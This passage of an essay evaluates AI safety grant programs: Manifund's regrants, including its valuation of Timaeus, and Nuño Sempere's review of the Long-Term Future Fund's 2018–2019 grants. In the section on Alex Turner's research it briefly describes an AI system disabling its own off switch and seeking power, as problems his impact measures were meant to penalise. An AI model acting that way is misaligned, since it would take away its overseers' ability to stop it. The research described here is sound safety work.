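|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training | $143,000, August 2023 | Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch | Merged into Resolution, which won a $160 million grant | Yes |
| Robert Long's research on AI consciousness | $7,200, October 2023 | Joel Becker | Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million | Apparently |
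| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom, research tools | $2,500 and $25,000, July 2023 | Austin Chen, Marcus Abramovitch | Widely used software for studying AI models | Neuronpedia among the first; Bloom unclear |
| WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge | $190,000, January 2024 | Dan Hendrycks | A standard benchmark in its field | Unclear |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | Joel Becker, Evan Hubinger | Grew from a part-time project to five full-time staff | Yes, from outside |
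| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger, Marcus Abramovitch | Grew from eight people to about 40 and tests models for AI companies | No, followed about $2 million |

The grants total about $741,000. Apollo and WMDP account for 71% of that, and they are weak examples of finding a project before anyone else. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already backed Apollo, as Manifund acknowledges. Hendrycks coauthored the paper that introduced WMDP, so he didn't need to discover it. His grant paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and other weapons. Researchers use the questions to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model.

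Long's grant was the smallest except for Neuronpedia's. He is a philosopher who wanted to run experiments relevant to AI consciousness but wasn't sure whether to ask AI companies for access to their models. Becker, who had briefly shared a house with him, thought the hesitation was absurd. On the grant page, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Becker wrote that he wanted to buy the time Long was spending on interviews and job applications. He estimated this at 20 hours a week for five weeks, rounded it up to 120 hours, and paid $60 an hour. He admitted that Long didn't, in some sense, need the money.

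Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch". It helped him finish a paper with Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, on whether a model's statements about itself could be evidence of its moral status. Other researchers have since built on the idea. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours confirms that Long founded Eleos. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies should start preparing for the possibility that some of their systems will soon have interests of their own. In late 2025, Eleos had only three staff, but hardly anyone else was working on AI welfare full-time.

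Neuronpedia began as a game in which players explained what individual parts of an AI model respond to. It became a reference site for researchers who study those parts, and its founder, Johnny Lin, worked on it with Bloom, according to the project's Manifund page. In a final report, Lin thanked Manifund's team for being "our first donors". An early post about Neuronpedia also mentions a short-term grant from an effective altruist fund, so Manifund wasn't the only early supporter. Bloom's $25,000 from Abramovitch covered half of his minimum budget, and an individual donor gave the rest.

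### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund argues that the grant to Timaeus alone justifies the whole program. The team wanted six months to test an approach it called developmental interpretability, based on the idea that structure inside a neural network forms in sudden steps during training, and that researchers who can detect these steps may understand the finished model better. In its 2023 Manifund proposal, the team wrote that it had no other funding yet but had applied to two other programs.

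Manifund (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new AI safety organization. Resolution had received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. About half of Resolution's founding team seemed to come from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but Manifund credited Timaeus with only 20% to be cautious. It then compared that share with the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023:

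$160 million × 20% = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

$143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

The result is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had regranted in total. The conclusion holds as long as Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant, even if every other regrant was worthless.

Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its imaginary shares every year. Its calculation leaves out dilution, which reduces earlier investors' share of a real startup when the company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept 51% of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The table shows how much dilution changes the result.

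| Timaeus's share of the credit | Value of the regrants, by Manifund's method | Value if later rounds each sold 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 14% | $5.3 million | $2.7 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

With these sales, Timaeus would need about 27% of the credit for the program to break even. That is still possible, since it supplied about half of the founding team.

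A bigger problem is that the calculation measures how much money was raised rather than its effect on safety. Resolution could spend all $160 million without making AI any safer, and the result of the calculation would be the same. The size of the grant shows that a large foundation with specialist staff thought highly of the team, which is useful evidence but still one funder's prediction.

It is also unclear what would have happened without the regrants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023, so the project might well have gone ahead anyway. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland told Manifund that the early money let the team start months sooner, and Manifund argues that a few months can matter a great deal when AI is advancing so quickly. Even so, the regrantors deserve much less credit for helping Timaeus start sooner than they would if it could not have started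 without them.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out Timaeus's research plan. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reviewed the paper and called the plan one of the most interesting in the field, with some reservations. Timaeus said in its next proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that the first grant had shown that the approach worked.

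That next proposal had a less impressive result. Timaeus asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. In *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, it reported that it had never started one project and had not built the tool promised in another. A third contributed to a different paper, and the fourth produced a position paper and ongoing research. Other funders paid for most of the team's work during this period. The outcome isn't surprising, since Timaeus got only 12% of what it asked for, but it shows that a founder's later success is weak evidence of what a particular grant paid for.

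### What happened to the other grants

The six successes account for about 14% of the money Manifund has regranted. Manifund chose them by asking Claude, an AI model, to rank its past grants, then taking the top five and the eighth. Manifund publishes a dashboard of every regrant, but there doesn't seem to be a public count of how many projects delivered, stalled or disappeared.

Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who helps run the AI safety training program MATS, funded an attempt to measure the impact of AI safety organizations and wrote at the time that he knew of very little public work of this kind. He paid only part of the cost, partly because he had connections to some of the organizations.

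A Manifund newsletter from the program's first months lists twelve grants worth about $607,000, a small sample that gives some idea of the other results. The six largest grants make up 95% of the money.

| Project | Amount listed | What is publicly known | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $310,000 | Became an established testing organization | Delivered |
| Timaeus | $112,000 | Continued its research and later joined Resolution | Delivered |
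| Paper on agency and disempowerment | $60,000 | Work unfinished at the last update | Still in progress |
| Bacteria to prevent tooth decay | $40,000 | Startup obtained the bacteria and began giving them to people | Delivered |
| Activation steering with brain–computer interfaces | $30,000 | No report found | No public information |
| Joseph Bloom's research | $25,000 | Released a widely used software library | Delivered |

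The disempowerment project paid two mathematics students to define what it would mean for an AI system to take power away from people. A third of their budget in *Agency and (Dis)Empowerment* was for tax. In their update on Manifund, they reported that they had visited researchers at Google DeepMind, reviewed earlier work and tried several definitions, but hadn't finished.

The activation steering project, described in *Activation vector steering with BCI*, was about controlling a model by changing its internal activity. An April 2025 copy of Lisa Thiergart's Manifund profile shows two donations of $15,000 but no report. The tooth decay startup belonged to Aaron Silverbook, who later won the ACX grant for novels about well-behaved AI.

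Four of the six grants in the newsletter delivered, but a newsletter tends to feature grants its writers are pleased with, and three of those four are also on the 2026 list of successes. The success rate for all 54 grants made in 2023 could be much lower.

On Manifund, too, a missing report is only weak evidence that a project failed. Long apologized for a "ridiculously slow update" on one of the program's best grants, and Timaeus closed its second grant more than a year after the funded work stopped. Lucy Farnik, another AI safety researcher, finished her project but forgot to close it.

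Becker's grants are a more complete sample, because he listed all eight in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. They came to about $51,000, including $2,500 that the founder of the Base Rate Times hadn't claimed. Manifund later included two of them, to Long and ChinaTalk, in its list of successes, and those two account for almost half the money. Becker was the first donor to nearly all of his grantees, and most of them later raised significant sums elsewhere.

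### Part-timers against professionals

Manifund's main argument for regranting is that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". A professional with millions to spend funds the best projects first and ends with ones that barely meet the standard, while someone with a small budget can spend it all on the one or two best projects they know. Manifund adds that nobody can know every field, and that finding more part-time grantmakers is easier than expanding a foundation.

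Comparing the first $100,000 with the last is right for a donor with $100,000 to give, because money added to a large fund will pay for the fund's weakest grants.

But the argument fails if the part-timer's best project would have been funded anyway. Suppose a regrantor gives $100,000 to a project that does three times as much good per dollar as a large foundation's weakest grant. If the foundation was about to fund that project, it can now spend the $100,000 on another grant about as good as its weakest. The donor then achieves no more than by giving to the foundation directly. Regrantors therefore need to find projects that other funders would miss or fund too late.

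Becker had expected to do this through his large professional network, but only one of his eight grants came from asking people he knew for recommendations. He suspected that people don't naturally look out for new projects, and that a share of $50,000 was too small for the most ambitious ones. He also worried that regranting would be hard to expand, because each regrantor hears about only a few good projects, so the first grants look unusually strong and later ones soon get worse.

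This is a problem for Manifund's plans. If it can raise $5 million, it wants to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each to start with, twice the amount it used in its own argument, and 20 others $50,000 each. Becker now makes much larger grants, including about $150,000 to Lyptus Research, according to his Manifund profile. That is roughly three times everything he gave in his first year.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, agrees that finding projects matters most. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, he writes that a grantmaker with $1 million creates $9 million of extra value by finding a project that does ten times as much good per dollar as the minimum standard, but only $500,000 by correctly judging that a project is 1.5 times as good as the standard, or half as good.

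Stein-Perlman also describes a risk that seems especially serious for part-timers. If several funders have seen a project and only one wants it, that funder may be the one who overestimated it. A regrantor who looks for projects that others have passed over will often face this problem. The usual remedy is to ask the other funders why they said no, but some of their reasons may be confidential. Stein-Perlman warns that many of these points come from reasoning rather than experience, and admits to not being good at finding small grants.

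Linchuan Zhang reached similar views after becoming a part-time grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022. He thought the best applications were far better than the borderline ones, even when judged in advance, so spending days on a borderline case was usually a waste. He also found that approving an excellent grant makes less difference than it seems to, because another funder would probably have paid for it, and that much of the benefit is in saving busy people time.

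All of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were part-time when Zhang joined, and most had demanding jobs elsewhere, so such a fund differs from Manifund's regrantors mainly in that its managers decide together rather than alone. Ozzie Gooen, who had served on the fund, argued for deciding together when Manifund announced its program. He had liked the fund's system of averaging its managers' votes, and suggested hiring someone to investigate applicants for all the regrantors and check on their progress later. Chen replied that working in teams takes time, and that he would rather move quickly on grants below about $20,000.

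Averaging votes would probably have stopped some bad grants, but it could also have stopped Becker from paying a former housemate who didn't really need the money. Neither side has tested this by giving the same proposals to both a committee and individual regrantors.

Manifund's *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* lists five things a grant program needs: money, good judgment ("taste"), a supply of good proposals ("dealflow"), people who do the legwork ("hustle"), and trust between everyone involved. The list helps explain how the two sides can end up arguing about different things. Professionals may well have better taste on average, but the case for regrantors rests mostly on dealflow. In ACX Grants, Alexander's readers supply the proposals and his years of blogging have built trust, so he can rely on evaluators for some of the judgment.

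Good proposals could reach Manifund without going through personal contacts. Hoogland posted the Timaeus proposal through the public open call, a method that had disappointed the Future Fund, and Neuronpedia's proposal arrived the same way. Contacts still helped, since Hubinger had been Hoogland's mentor and already trusted the Timaeus team.

### Were the regrantors amateurs?

Most of the people behind Manifund's successes were experts in the field they funded, though grantmaking wasn't their job. Hubinger and Hume worked at Anthropic, Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, and Kidd helped run MATS. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. They knew the research and often the researchers, as a biology professor who reviews grant applications does. Their results support giving budgets to experts outside foundations, but are little evidence of whether a blog's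 readers could choose well.

This closeness also creates conflicts of interest. Hume gave $150,000 to MATS while Kidd, its co-director, was a fellow regrantor. There is no sign that this affected the decision. Hume publicly explained the grant by saying that MATS had trained impressive people, including a founder of Apollo. But when regrantors, grantees and later funders know one another, later fundraising is weaker evidence that a project was good.

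Weinberg was closer to an amateur. When Manifund announced its regrantors, a commenter objected to her $50,000 budget because she was young, had little experience and was married to Chen. Chen answered that the two of them needed to make grants to build a good website for regrantors. Weinberg was later one of the first people to get excited about Timaeus, and offered to add 10% to whatever other regrantors gave. Hubinger, an expert, accepted and put in $100,000, which was most of the money.

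Abramovitch, who ran a trading firm, has the best record of anyone without a background in AI research. He helped fund three of the six successes. Hubinger also supported two of them, Timaeus and Apollo. Abramovitch found the third, Bloom, himself, but Bloom already had a strong record and a recommendation from Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field.

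## An outside check on the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018–2019 grants

Alexander and Manifund reported mostly on grants they had made or arranged themselves. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who won an ACX grant later in 2021, looked up what had become of another funder's projects in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). He was surprised that neither the Fund nor one of its large donors had already done so.

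### The Fund in 2018 and 2019

Nick Beckstead, who later led the FTX Future Fund, chose the Fund's first grants. He gave mostly to established organizations and published little about his reasons. A committee then took over. *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (2018) names its members as Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka. They gave more money to individuals and publicly explained each grant.

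The committee rushed to finish its first round before the end-of-year season for charitable giving. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), more than 50 small projects applied, and the committee would have liked to make about $250,000 in grants. It had about $120,000 and too little time to check many of the promising applications, so it made five grants totaling $95,500.

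The next round was nine times as large. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the committee to reopen applications for two weeks, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Members voted independently, then discussed the candidates until they agreed on 21 grants worth $875,150. Three organizations together received $250,000 of this. The rest went to individuals and small projects in grants of $10,000 to $70,000, and several recipients were just starting out in alignment research.

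The member most in favor of a grant usually wrote up the reasons for it. Some write-ups were two sentences long, while Habryka's could run to several pages and included his doubts. He was least confident about a $10,000 grant for someone to study AI safety before starting a doctorate, and said he would have talked to the applicant further if he'd had slightly more time. He also disclosed that he shared a house with one grantee and was technically an employee of another, the Center for Applied Rationality. The Center, which teaches reasoning skills, received the largest grant, $150,000.

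Zhu recommended three grants of $30,000 for independent research to clarify basic ideas in AI safety. He thought the research directions were promising and said he learned a lot whenever he talked to the recipients. He had founded a company with one of them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of alignment, were to assess the results.

Some readers harshly criticized the April grants. Another reader found the report more informative than a typical GiveWell report and worried that rude comments would discourage other funders from being so open. Sempere would have had little to compare the results with if the fund had not published its reasons.

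### How Sempere graded the grants

Sempere chose these two rounds because their grantees had at least two years to produce something. He therefore left out the $415,697 in grants listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) and the $466,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) paid out that November.

For each project, he read the Fund's reasons for the grant and briefly searched Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site for the rationalist community. He noted what he found, then graded the project on whether it had achieved the purpose the Fund had described, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He didn't have the original applications. He contacted a few grantees but mostly relied on public information, partly to save time and partly to see how much an outsider could learn that way.

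He left five grants, worth $195,000 in total, ungraded because of possible conflicts of interest. He doesn't name the grants, but they probably include the two to Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the review and received $90,000 in these rounds.

| Sempere's grade | Grants | Money | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| About as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
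| Short of what was hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% | 100% |

Including the five ungraded grants, the total is 28 grants worth $998,650, but the Fund's two reports list only 26, worth $970,650. The Fund also recommended a $28,000 grant, which a private donor paid for, to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to winners of mathematics competitions. Sempere may have included it, which would explain the difference in money but still leave one grant unexplained.

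Eleven of the 23 graded projects (48%) did at least as well as expected. Counting the six projects with very little information as successes would raise the share to 74%. Weighted by grant size, the range is 41% to 76%. The 48% happens to match the share of ACX projects that delivered as proposed, but the standards are different. Sempere could judge a project a success or a disappointment whether or not it delivered what it had proposed.

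Sempere described the result as a success rate of 30 to 40% but didn't show how he calculated it. That range would be consistent with dividing by all 28 grants, which gives 39% by number and 33% by money. This method would count the five ungraded grants as unsuccessful.

The six grants he could find little about were also larger, averaging about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others. In a group that small, a single large grant could account for the difference.

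### The two grades he published

Sempere kept most of his assessments private but published two. One was of Robert Miles, who had received $39,000 to make YouTube videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere graded him "more successful than expected".

Nine videos at that average would get about 963,000 views, or roughly four cents a view for the $39,000. Sempere assumed that Miles would need a similar grant every year and arrived at seven cents. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so Sempere suggested 30 cents as a more cautious figure that gave the Fund only part of the credit. He thought even that was cheap. But he said the videos' value depended mainly on whether they produced researchers or donors, or changed society in some other way, which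 view counts don't measure.

The other published grade went to Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists that had received $50,000. Its organizer, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant had kept it running until 2020, when it became financially independent and moved online. It was holding 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations.

Sempere graded Kocherga "as successful as expected". About 100 people a week were already attending before the grant, so Kocherga had survived the pandemic but hardly grown. In its application, the team had hoped to hire two more people and develop a model for building similar communities elsewhere. Someone who gave those plans more weight could have chosen a lower grade.

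### Was the Fund too cautious?

Sempere was a little disappointed by the success rate, though he thought it might mean the Fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the Fund wasn't taking enough risk. Another noticed that roughly equal numbers of projects had done better than expected, as expected, and worse than expected, which suggested to that reader that the Fund's expectations had been realistic.

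That depends on whose expectations Sempere meant. When a reader asked, he said the projects were too different to compare on one scale, so he had judged each on its own terms. But most of the Fund's write-ups don't give a probability of success or say what an average result would look like, so Sempere had to set the expectations himself, after he had seen the results.

The top grade also doesn't distinguish a project that slightly exceeded expectations from one that transformed its field. One reader pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99% of the total benefit without changing the table. Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was one of the post's main weaknesses. A reader who wanted a higher grade for extreme successes suggested Roam Research, a note-taking company, as a possible example. Its $20,000 grant came in November 2019, after the rounds Sempere covered.

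Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to have done much better than the others. Gooen, who had read the private version, agreed and distinguished such experience from prestige. He said that few of the grades had surprised him, and that regular readers of the two forums could probably have guessed most of them.

Miles fits the pattern because he already had a YouTube channel. But a funder that always waits for this kind of evidence will favor people who can afford to work unpaid first.

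In reply to another reader, Sempere added that conferences and workshops had generally succeeded, and that individuals had done better than organizations, though there were few organizations. Researchers with clear plans had also tended to do well. He admitted that he might be calling plans unclear because they had failed.

### Silence and privacy

Sempere at first took a lack of public information as a sign of failure. After following up on some of these grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

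Finding no trace of a project is still some evidence that it failed. Suppose 60 of 100 projects succeed, and 80% of the successes leave a trace that an outsider can find, compared with 40% of the failures. Then 12 successes and 24 failures leave no trace, so a project without one has a one in three chance of having succeeded. If successes and failures were equally likely to leave no trace, that chance would be 60%, the same as for any other project.

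One reader thought an evaluator should write "it's unclear what happened" about a named person, since that person might have fallen ill or taken a better job. The same reader was more willing to criticize a funder if most of its grants left no trace, because it's unlikely that there was an innocent explanation for every one.

Sempere withheld the other assessments because he thought they could embarrass people who had taken reasonable risks, and because a hasty mistake could damage someone's reputation. He asked on the forum whether this was the right choice. Some readers suggested showing drafts to the people he had assessed, which would catch errors but take much longer. One reader worried that public assessments might deter people from applying for grants, especially for speculative projects. Because the grades are private, readers can't check them or tell what he counted as a failure.

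He did show the private version to some of the Fund's managers. Some told him that it was at least somewhat useful.

### Three alignment grantees after 2021

Sempere's grades for the next three grantees aren't public, but their later work shows how much a grade can depend on its timing.

The Fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student who supported himself by teaching, so he could spend more time on alignment. He was working on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from causing drastic side effects. His method gives the system a range of randomly generated goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could achieve them. For example, disabling its own off switch would make many goals easier to achieve, so the method would penalize that action.

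Habryka admired how Turner worked. Turner had publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, asked for criticism early, and quickly developed original ideas. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to solve the main problems of alignment. He recommended the grant partly because other researchers he trusted were more enthusiastic.

Turner's record would have impressed an evaluator in June 2021, because NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had selected his 2020 paper on the method for a special presentation. But at the end of his doctorate in 2022, Turner called the method "pointless" for aligning very advanced AI. He wished he had stopped working much earlier on both the method and his mathematical theory of why AI systems might seek power.

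In 2024 Turner wrote that impact measures had "not yet mattered" but might one day help AI agents recognize when to check with a person. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and simulated games, and hadn't foreseen the importance of language models. He was more critical of the power-seeking theory, and sometimes imagined retracting one of the papers because it might mislead people.

By then Turner had become better known for steering vectors, which are patterns added to a language model's internal activity to change its answers. For example, adding the difference between the model's responses to "Love" and "Hate" makes its writing more positive. He joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and was still a research scientist there in 2026.

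Habryka doubted the project but believed in Turner, and that judgment looks good in hindsight. It's harder to say what the $30,000 achieved, because Turner developed steering vectors about four years later, in a different project, and he already had a way to pay for his doctorate.

Johannes Heidecke received $25,000 for AI Safety Camp, where aspiring researchers worked together online for several weeks and then met for nine days near Madrid. Habryka had heard good things from past participants but wasn't sure he had seen significant results, and he worried about conflicts between people at the camp. The Fund gave $29,000 to a later camp that November.

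Heidecke, apparently the same person, started at OpenAI in 2021, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He was its head of safety systems for two years before leaving in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* links his departure to a merger of the company's safety and research teams. His career is weak evidence about the camp, because the grant was meant to help its participants and he was an organizer. Donors who think OpenAI makes AI more dangerous might also not count a senior job there as a benefit.

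The Fund gave $60,000 over the two rounds to Ought, a nonprofit that tried to put AI alignment ideas into practice. Ought went on to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Longterm Wiki's *Aiming to implement AI alignment concepts in real-world applications* lists four much larger grants to Ought between 2018 and 2022, together worth about $8.1 million. If funders shared the credit for Elicit in proportion to the money they gave, the Fund would get less than 1%.

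### What an outsider can see

As an outside evaluator, Sempere didn't need grantees to reply, so he could include people who would have ignored a survey. They also had no chance to make their results sound better unless he contacted them. One of the Fund's managers wrote in 2019 that they expected to review old grants when the same people applied again, because a decision would then be at stake. Habryka did this for an organizer of an AI safety event, whose good reviews counted in favor of a second grant. But people whose projects fail may be less likely to apply again, so these reviews will tend to miss them.

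The Fund had access to information that Sempere didn't, including the applications, confidential references and reports that grantees sent to the charity that ran EA Funds. If MIRI's researchers assessed the work of Zhu's three grantees, a Fund manager could ask the researchers what they thought, while an outsider who found no published papers might conclude that nothing had happened. Sempere suggested using the grantees' reports to make reviews like his routine.

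He was also only partly an outsider. He belonged to the same small community as many of the grantees, so he had conflicts of interest and could not grade the grants that made up about a fifth of the money. A complete stranger could have graded all 28 grants, but would have found it much harder to judge the quality of the alignment research.

The Fund had changed a lot by the time Sempere published his review. Zhu left in early 2020, and the Fund recruited two managers with backgrounds in AI safety to evaluate AI safety projects more carefully (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes another new team, which expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year. Commenters therefore doubted that results from 2018 and 2019 were a good guide to the Fund's current choices.

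The head of EA Funds welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any similar review that got enough votes from forum readers, whatever its conclusions. The Fund doesn't seem to have published its own project-by-project review of these rounds. About three years after Sempere's post, another forum user looked up some of EA Funds' later grants and complained that there were still too few reports on outcomes.

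Later grants are also harder for outsiders to check. *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* announced that recipients could opt out of the public reports, and someone repeating Sempere's search would have no names to look up for those who did.
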